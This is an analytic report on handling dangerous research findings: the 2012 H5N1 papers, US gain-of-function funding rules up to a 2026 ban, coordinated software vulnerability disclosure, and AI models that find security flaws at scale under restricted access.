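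*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute delayed them by a few months and halted one line of research for a year. Nobody is publicly known to have misused either paper. But the board was worried about a rare catastrophe, and some years without one cannot show that it was wrong.

### Why redaction failed

Ken Berns, a member of the board, explained its change of mind more bluntly than the official findings did. *One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 article on the dispute, quotes him as saying that officials had found "they couldn't make redaction work". He said there was no good international system for sending the details to those who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. If he was right, the only practical alternative to full publication in March was to keep the details from defenders as well as attackers, so the vote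 is weaker evidence than it seems that the details were safe to print.

A working system would have needed someone to decide which readers had a legitimate need for the material. Public health laboratories, animal health services and university researchers in many countries could have made a good case. Someone would have had to check them, send the material securely and trust them all to keep it confidential under different national laws. The WHO group thought nobody could set this up quickly enough. Both the majority and the minority on the American board said the world needed such a system for future cases.

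Both teams had also used well-known techniques, and some people at the WHO meeting thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the editors had removed. That argument applies only to experts, so redaction might still have stopped the moderately skilled attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". The WHO group's report gives no estimate of how many such people there were.

Countries with H5N1 outbreaks supplied virus samples to laboratories abroad. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's members agreed on terms for sharing both the samples and the benefits of research on them. If the United States had restricted the results to a list of approved readers, a country that had supplied viruses could have been denied access. The board's chair said that the United States did not intend to dominate a global issue or to keep information from people with a legitimate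 need, but without a working system he could not show how those people would get it.

Finally, the board became involved very late, when the viruses already existed, Fouchier had told a conference about his, and the manuscripts were with the journals. The board concluded that scientists and officials should identify such problems early in the research, well before a manuscript is ready. A funding agency can do that because researchers have to describe their experiments before they get the money.

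### Controlling the experiments

The government issued its first general policy on dual-use biology on 29 March 2012, as the board began its second meeting. Funding agencies had to look for projects that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and that might produce any of seven worrying effects, such as greater transmissibility. If an agency could not reduce the risks enough, it could ask the authors to redact their papers, classify the research under the Reagan directive of 1985, or refuse to fund it. Epstein notes that the policy would have caught both H5N1 projects at the proposal stage. But the policy set no higher standard for experiments that might start a pandemic than for other dual-use work.

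In February 2013 the health department added stricter conditions for experiments that could make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. Officials above the level of the funding agency had to approve each project. Researchers had to show that they could not answer the question with a safer method and that the virus they planned to make could arise naturally. Epstein calls this last condition the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. A virus that would never arise in nature is most likely to hurt people by escaping or being stolen from the laboratory that made it, so studying it creates a new risk and offers little protection.

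A series of accidents in 2014 led to broader action. Leading government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories could safely contain any pathogen they handled. Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group urged limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined a rival group, Scientists for Science, which answered that researchers could do such work safely and that the results of such work were often too unpredictable for an accurate assessment.

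On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or better able to spread through the air among mammals. Agency heads could exempt a project if public health or national security urgently required it. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review system.

Under the 2017 rules, a project needed high-level review if scientists could reasonably expect it to produce an enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Reviewers assessed the pathogen the experiment would produce, whatever organism it started with. The rules exempted vaccine production and the monitoring of natural viruses. They also softened the "No Blue Sky" principle, so that the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic but did not have to be one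 that nature could produce.

In seven years the health department reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded the safer parts of another and rejected the last. Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. The other possible explanation for the gap is that most of the relevant research never reached the reviewers. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported critics' long-standing complaint that successive policies had failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments.

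The definition mattered even more after the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, the home of a coronavirus laboratory that had received NIH money. NIH had decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 review applied to the work it funded there. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. Epstein explains that Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required the special review. NIH says that the viruses in the project were too different from the pandemic virus to have given rise to it. Epstein finds no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with infected animals.

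In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the earlier policies into one. The new policy extended high-level review to pathogens likely to cause moderate disease, because COVID-19 had shown how much damage a virus of modest virulence could do. It also ended the automatic exemption for vaccine and monitoring work. But it dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, which Epstein found hard to explain. He feared that researchers could now defend almost any risk by pointing to knowledge that might one day be useful. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in the *New York Times*. He found it clearer than the old rules but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

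### The 2025 order and the suspended projects

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and directed agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In its *Implementation Update* of 7 May, NIH told the scientists it funded to check their own projects for such work. In June, NIH announced that it would end support for these projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Researchers had until the end of that month to finish checking, according to the University of Maine.

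The suspensions give the best available evidence of how much a broad rule can disrupt research. NIH said in July 2026 that 40 projects it had suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, and about half of them involved tuberculosis. The figures come from Sara Reardon's report in *Science*, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). A year earlier, Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, had counted more than 40 suspended projects, including at least 22 tuberculosis awards. The group opposed the suspensions, but its count is close to NIH's.

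Tuberculosis kills more people than any other disease caused by a single infectious agent. Treatment Action Group, a campaign group, put the toll at 1.3 million in a year. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually regard it as a likely cause of a sudden, uncontrollable outbreak. Most of the projects would probably not have met the 2017 definition, which required that a pathogen be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably. The 2025 order had no such requirement. NIH flagged 12 of the tuberculosis awards because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment or harder to detect. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist drugs or evade the immune system, and some tried to weaken it.

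According to *Washington Post* reporting that the campaign group cites, NIH experts had judged nearly a dozen of these tuberculosis studies safe, but the agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added them to the list anyway. He also flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Some of the projects that NIH halted studied the antibodies people produce against dangerous viruses and did not use pathogens directly. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to object that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests (ASM, 2025).

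Forty projects are a small part of what NIH funds, and nobody knows what they would have discovered. The count also excludes scientists who avoided a topic because they expected trouble. But suspending studies that NIH's experts had reviewed and found safe stopped research and added little security.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement was due in 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026, and the government released it on 28 July. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research altogether. A project falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these seven outcomes:

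- making a biological agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
- making the agent resistant to a useful treatment or preventive measure, or helping it to evade detection
- making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing the species or tissues that the agent can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
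- creating or recreating an agent that has died out or that people have eradicated

The project must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or a loss of farm trade. These consequences can include an information hazard, so officials could refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what people would learn from it. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

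In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy a "paradigm shift" to a risk-based approach. The 2017 rules were already risk-based, since they depended on the pathogen an experiment would produce. The larger change is that a project that meets the definition can no longer get federal money. Under the earlier rules, officials could approve a dangerous experiment if they thought its benefits justified the risk.

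A footnote in the policy tells readers to weigh the possible negative consequences against the benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, but the main text describes dangerous research as work that nobody should do "in any circumstance". An official could therefore allow a drug-resistance study by relying on the footnote or stop it by relying on the main text. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, but it doesn't specify how much of the basic research behind them counts as development.

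### How researchers and reviewers must apply it

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must attest in writing whether the project is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the scientist's institution must certify the application. If the project might be such research, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts prepare an assessment of its risks and benefits. Before the federal review, they must also write a plan for changing the experiments so that no prohibited work takes place.

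The application then goes to a single independent review body for the whole government. Its members will be officials and outside specialists in fields including microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. They check that the project does not meet the definition and make a recommendation to the funding agency, if possible within 90 days. In an emergency, or for work critical to national security, they can do this in 30 days. The body must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations. Its independence answers a common complaint about the earlier systems, in which an agency or its parent department reviewed research it wanted to fund.

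Reviewers will rarely see a project if the scientist attests that it carries no such risk. The policy therefore allows the review body to audit a random sample of up to 25% of these attestations each year. If scientists find during a project that it may meet the definition, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

A scientist who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and eligibility for new life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may treat one scientist's violation as a violation by the institution. Grant terms will make compliance a condition of payment for purposes of the federal False Claims Act, so a false attestation could lead to a lawsuit as well as a lost grant.

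The restrictions on foreign work apply to a much wider range of research.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, anywhere | None |
| Research that might become dangerous gain-of-function research | Possible after the independent body's review |
| Any life sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | None |
| Other foreign research that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

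China is among the countries of concern, according to the *Science* report. The ban on funding research in these countries applies even to harmless work, as do the partner-based restrictions that other American agencies have adopted. The policy generally allows international collaboration, but foreign institutions must meet American safety standards. The safety case for the country ban is weak for the most dangerous experiments, because the government now refuses to fund them anywhere. In ordinary biology, the ban can protect American technology, but American scientists may lose their contacts in places where new diseases appear.

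The rules mostly don't cover privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must look for risky projects funded from other sources and report them to the government once a year. A company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although ignoring them could affect its chances of getting federal money later. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such work.

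The policy also exempts purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern. Scientists may use federal money to develop biological AI tools (models trained to predict or design biological molecules or sequences) and even to design a new agent on a computer. The restrictions apply once they propose to make it in a laboratory. A White House office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) observed that the policy alludes to AI's risks without banning its use in hazardous projects. The exemption protects much harmless research, but it also depends on laboratory work remaining a barrier to making an agent after someone publishes the design.

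The policy only suggests steps for journals. They "should consider" setting up procedures for papers on potentially dangerous research, and their editors could review such papers more strictly than usual. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and how their institution reviewed the work. The government can also require scientists to tell a publisher about the research before they submit it, as part of a project's safety plan. The policy does not provide the secure system for sharing sensitive details that the whole biosecurity board wanted in 2012. If a permitted project produces an unexpectedly dangerous result, its authors and editors will face much the same choice as Fouchier and *Science* did.

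### What is in force

Press reports, including Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), said the policy would take effect in mid-November 2026. The policy itself sets several deadlines, all counted from 20 July.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | Agencies set up the independent review body |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Agencies issue guidance to research institutions, and officials publish a list of entities of concern |
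| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Agencies complete their own implementing guidance and add the new terms to grants; institutions set up their review committees |

The mid-November date matches the deadline for guidance to institutions. The *Science* report gave 26 October, 90 days after the public release, as the date for the review body.

The new policy has replaced the 2024 one, but the government cannot operate most of it without the guidance and the review body. Until both exist, the suspension under the 2025 order continues. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, confirmed that the flagged projects would remain paused until the agency had set its own requirements. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed them as paused in September. The October and November deadlines have passed, but that does not lift the suspension.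 The projects were probably still on hold in early December, as there was no public sign that NIH had issued its requirements.

The delay most hurts research that the policy would permit. A tuberculosis project that the review body might clear in 90 days has to wait until that body exists.

### Who supports the policy and who objects

Bhattacharya argues that the ban protects Americans from research that could endanger their lives, and that independent review will make scientists and funding agencies more accountable. The record of the 2017 system supports his second point. If the health department reviewed four projects in seven years while dozens of institutions may have been doing relevant work, relying on scientists and funders to submit their own projects was not enough. When an accident could kill millions, a ban also has the advantage that applicants cannot persuade reviewers to make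 an exception.

The American Society for Microbiology said that the policy's categories are so broad that they will make it harder to fight infectious disease and respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the policy was a step towards bringing other countries up to American safety standards. For research in the United States, he wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Better facilities would reduce accidents but would not stop someone from misusing a published method.

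Lipsitch's view is harder to dismiss as professional self-interest, because he has long wanted stricter controls. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked, reported that he cautiously supported the 2025 order. A year later he said that the possible ways of carrying out the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The seven outcomes could describe much of ordinary microbiology. Only a judgment about "significant" consequences separates that research from the prohibited work, and two careful officials could judge the same project differently.

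Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. She also pointed out that researchers may be unable to predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. Epstein had already answered a similar objection to earlier rules, arguing that any review before an experiment has to rely on expectations and that it would make no sense to finish the work to learn whether anyone should have started it. The test in the new policy is whether experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a dangerous outcome, which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely.

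That is a reasonable standard for a reviewer, but the scientist has to apply it first and can lose funding for five years for getting it badly wrong. A scientist who is unsure can declare the possible risk and accept months of review, or choose a safer topic. Audits will not reveal the experiments that scientists decided not to propose. The agencies could reduce this deterrent effect by publishing examples of permitted and prohibited work, and the suspended tuberculosis projects would be a good place to start.

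## Disclosing flaws in software

The biosecurity board abandoned redaction in 2012 partly because nobody had a way to send the details only to people who needed them. Computer-security researchers already had such an arrangement, called coordinated disclosure. It is easier to run for software because there is usually an obvious person to tell about a flaw, the program's maker, who can also fix it.

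### From silence to coordinated disclosure

In the late 1980s, a researcher who found a flaw typically told the maker or the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The US government set up the centre after a self-spreading program disrupted the early internet in 1988. The centre normally warned the public only once a fix existed. Makers had little reason to hurry, since customers could not complain about flaws they did not know about. Some makers left reports unanswered for months.

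Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, and from 1993 they posted complete details of flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, where makers, customers and criminals could all read them on the same day. This embarrassed makers into acting and let administrators switch off vulnerable programs, but it also gave attackers instructions before anyone had a patch. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy".

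Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between keeping a flaw secret and publishing it immediately, usually with a deadline for publication. The CERT Coordination Center adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, a team that Google formed in 2014 to find flaws in its own and other companies' products, later made 90 days the best-known deadline.

### From private report to publication

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free software library that billions of devices use for secure connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

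In Anthropic's usual process, a security specialist reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and checks that nobody has already fixed it. The specialist then sends a private report to the maintainers, the people who look after the program's code, and suggests a patch where possible. The maintainers confirm the problem, repair it and release an update. They may also publish an advisory. The flaw gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. The wolfSSL maintainers had released their patch by 22 May 2026. Anthropic then described the danger in general terms but held back its technical analysis for some weeks, because many users would not yet have updated.

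Suppose a finder reports a flaw on 1 June, under the limits that Anthropic and many others used in 2026. If the maintainers release a patch on 1 July, the finder waits about 45 days and publishes the full details on 15 August. If there is no patch, the finder publishes on 30 August, 90 days after the report. If the maintainers have not answered after 30 days, the finder asks an outside coordinator to reach them. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic allows only seven days, with a possible extension.

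Without a deadline for publishing a flaw, the maker would decide how long its customers went without knowing about it, as in the 1980s. A fixed date also protects the finder from suspicion of bargaining with the maker or favouring one company over another. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Other pressures on makers were also growing, so the deadline may not explain the whole drop. When a maker misses the deadline, publication puts customers at risk, though they had no part in the delay.

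### Flaws that governments keep

Intelligence agencies and militaries want some flaws to stay unpatched. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that an intelligence agency with a stock of many unpatched flaws can break into a new target quickly, but needs a steady supply because software makers keep fixing them. The same flaw often exists on computers used by the agency's own citizens, hospitals and ministries, and they remain exposed while the agency keeps it secret.

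The United States government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies discover. Officials put the process in writing in 2010, and the White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that discovers a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations. The board tries to agree and votes if it cannot. If it decides to disclose the flaw, an agency tells the product's maker, normally within seven working days. Otherwise, the board must reconsider its decision each year.

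Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the process as generally favouring disclosure, but outsiders have trouble checking this. The National Security Agency (NSA) said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The charter also exempts some flaws that the government obtains under confidentiality agreements with contractors or foreign partners. The NSA, perhaps the agency with the most to lose from disclosure, runs the board's secretariat.

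The best-known flaw that the government kept secret is a weakness in Microsoft Windows that the NSA exploited with a tool called EternalBlue. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the group put the tool online on 14 April.

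On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded payment. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, other attackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, a more destructive program that caused about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate.

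Secrecy failed here because the NSA could not protect what it knew about the flaw. An agency that estimates how likely an enemy is to discover a flaw also has to consider the chance that someone will steal it from the agency. But Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before WannaCry struck, and most victims had not installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given them years instead of weeks to do so, though it would not have protected organisations that never update their computers.

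### Laws that require reports to the state

An agency can also collect flaws that other people find, if the law requires them to report. China introduced such a law in 2021. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers a very different set of flaws. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its reporting website the same day (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

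| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that companies must report | All flaws they discover in their products | Only flaws that attackers are already exploiting |
| First report | Within 48 hours | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 |
| Who receives it | The industry ministry | A national incident response team and ENISA |
| Who sees it next | The police ministry and the national response centre, which has partners of its own | Response teams in other member states where the product is on sale |

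China's rules also forbid researchers to publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with both the product's owner and the ministry. They may not publish code that demonstrates an attack. Cary and Del Rosso found that the national response centre shares flaws with organisations including a contractor with links to military hacking and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The state therefore learns of flaws before the products' makers have fixed them. A US congressional commission, the USCC, concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

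It is harder to show how much the 2021 rules added. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and it considered the rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso warned that less than a year of data was too little to establish a trend. The security ministry also already had another source of flaws, a separate database to which 151 companies supply at least 1,955 a year.

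The rules can also penalise ordinary coordinated disclosure. In late 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free logging program, to the foundation that maintains it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), the industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Defenders in China also lost information. Cary and Del Rosso found that one public database stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems in 2022.

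European legislators wanted the reports so that response teams could warn other users of a product under attack. The maker must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. A month after companies had to start reporting, nobody could yet say whether the warnings had prevented attacks. Organisations that support open-source software will have the same duty from December 2027.

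The main objection is that a central store of unpatched flaws is itself a target. In October 2023, 56 experts raised this with EU legislators in an open letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). They expected dozens of agencies to gain access to a live list of flaws they could not fix. Even a report without technical detail might give a skilled attacker enough information. EFF, a digital rights group that joined the letter, also feared that governments would add the flaws to their own arsenals. The experts asked legislators to ban that use and to require reports only after a fix had become public.

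The EU kept the 24-hour duty but allowed some delay in passing reports on. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a response team may, in exceptional circumstances, delay passing a notification to its counterparts on security grounds, which the Commission defined further in December 2025. The maker can also ask that ENISA see only part of a report at first. These provisions mean fewer people see a report, but the first team still has the information, and EternalBlue shows that even a secretive agency can lose such material. The stronger defence of the law is that it covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, so a theft would spread an existing danger to more attackers; China's store also includes flaws that attackers may not have found.

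### When AI began to find flaws in bulk

Until recently, all these arrangements handled a modest number of flaws, because finding a serious one took rare skill and often months of work. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

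Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model under the name Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public. It said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. The organisations included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. This managed access was meant to let defenders search their own code before attackers had a similar tool.

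In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Most of the partners' work is not public, because a company can repair its own product without announcing each flaw.

The public record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May figures come partly from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, in which Coopersmith (2026) copied them to a security mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

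| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from about 6% to 12%. That leaves more than 4,400 reports without one, though some may be wrong and maintainers may have fixed others without saying so. In May, Anthropic said finding flaws had become much easier than checking, reporting and repairing them. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down. They were also receiving many worthless AI-written reports from other people.

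Outside security firms check some of the findings before maintainers see them. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% as real, including flaws that someone had already reported and others that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports, nearly two-thirds of the total, to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. The 94.2% rate is weak evidence of how accurate those reports are.

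VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the sharpest criticism of the results. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, against more than 1,600 duplicates. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic service. They had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

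The curl result is a warning about unreviewed findings, although it comes from one project that experts had already searched heavily. The comparison of 217 fixes with nearly 38,000 findings is less fair, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of both sets of numbers, accepted part of the criticism but pointed out that the ledger omits fixes by partners such as Microsoft. VulnCheck noted that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. The rest may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have patched them in time.

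The ledger does let outsiders check whether Anthropic has rewritten a report since listing the finding. For each finding, it lists a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the full report. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can check whether it matches the hash.

### Who gets the model

Restricted access is unfair to smaller organisations. Most of the companies Anthropic named first were very large, and they could repair their products months before smaller competitors had the same help. A small software firm or a town hospital may need that help more, because it cannot afford a team of specialists. Anthropic also decided which defenders were trustworthy while selling its services to many of the same organisations.

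There are good reasons for Anthropic's choice of first partners. Flaws in Windows, the main browsers or a cloud service affect billions of people, including the customers of small firms, so repairing those products first protects the most people. Every extra user also raises the chance that the model's abilities reach an attacker. Anthropic has since widened access. It added about 150 organisations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August it made the successor model, Mythos 5, available for scanning business customers' code and offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. The business customers would receive the model's findings but could not use the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). In October it introduced a free scanner that sends open-source maintainers reports with proposed fixes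 (Gooding, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, 2026).

Sharing the findings without the model is a sensible compromise, because a small firm mainly needs to know what is wrong with its own code. But the firm still has to fix the code, and large firms keep their advantage in doing so. In three weeks last spring, business customers used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they owned. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to companies fixing their own code while volunteers worked through the slower disclosure process. Paying for maintainers' time may therefore do more to equalize protection than opening the model to everyone.

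Restriction also helps only for a limited time. Anthropic expected other companies to develop similar models soon, and some developers release open weights. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the danger of open weights by removing hacking material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Whether 90 days still fits

The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that a flaw would probably stay secret for that long, because two people rarely found the same one within a few months. AI makes duplicate discoveries more common, since if one model can find a flaw, another can too. In one example from VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that secures much of the world's internet traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw.

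Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch by comparing the old code with the new, and AI has made that much faster. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they often prepare fixes in public. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can use such clues to build working attacks, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

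In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic decided to shorten their deadlines. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) set out Project Zero's schedule, and Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later.

| | Earlier deadline | New deadline | Extra wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | Up to 30 days before; now none |
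| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 45 days before; 30 in future |

Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about waiting to publish the full details of a flaw after it is patched. Silvanovich thinks the wait gives users a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch almost at once. Anthropic still wants to give users time to update first. Her argument is persuasive when applied to skilled attackers with good AI tools, but a detailed explanation could still help attackers without those tools.

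A shorter disclosure deadline can help or backfire, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2% chance of finding a particular flaw on any day. The chance of finding it is about 16% over 90 days and 6% over 30. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the chances rise to about 60% and 26%, so patching within 30 days instead of 90 reduces the risk by much more than before. But suppose the maintainers cannot finish the patch until day 60. If the person who reported the flaw stays silent until then, the attacker has about a 45% chance of finding it first. If that person publishes on day 30, every attacker can learn of the flaw a month before users have a patch.

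A shorter deadline therefore protects people only if it makes the repair arrive sooner. The threat of bad publicity may persuade a large company to hire more engineers, but a volunteer with a full-time job can't do that. Anthropic had already found the old limit hard to apply. By November, more than 90 days had passed since it reported some serious flaws, but it had not published them and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

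Software makers raised a related worry with Project Zero, that if a deadline is too short, they may give up trying to meet it or repair flaws that have a publication date before more dangerous ones that don't. Silvanovich's gradual schedule is a reasonable answer to both concerns. Anthropic's faster change depends more on the help the company offers. Anthropic plans to include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible, agree with maintainers on how many reports they can handle, and grant a 14-day extension to those who are making progress. It will also negotiate longer timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws in a shared technical standard. Weaknesses in cryptographic designs, such as the one Mythos Preview helped to find in the proposed HAWK signature standard, can be even harder to repair.

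Even 30 days will sometimes be too long. In August 2026, researchers used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, and reported it to PHP's developers. Attacks began before the developers released a fix, according to Internetua (2026), which summarised an article by the journalist Chang Che. A week after the flaw became public, administrators had patched more than a quarter of the potentially vulnerable services in the United States but only 4% of those in China. Users of unpatched services could be protected only by other measures, such as switching off the vulnerable feature or blocking suspicious traffic.

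## Proving a code-breaking result without publishing it

Programmers can often repair a faulty program within weeks, but replacing an encryption method that banks, browsers and governments all use takes years. Someone who finds a way to break such encryption with fewer resources can't just tell one maker and wait for a patch. In March 2026 Google instead announced the resources an attack would need, kept the attack method secret, and published a mathematical proof that it had the central part of that method.

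### The dispute of the 1970s

Governments once did most of their cryptography research in secret. In 1976 two American academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The NSA, which intercepts foreign messages and protects American ones, feared that such papers would make both jobs harder.

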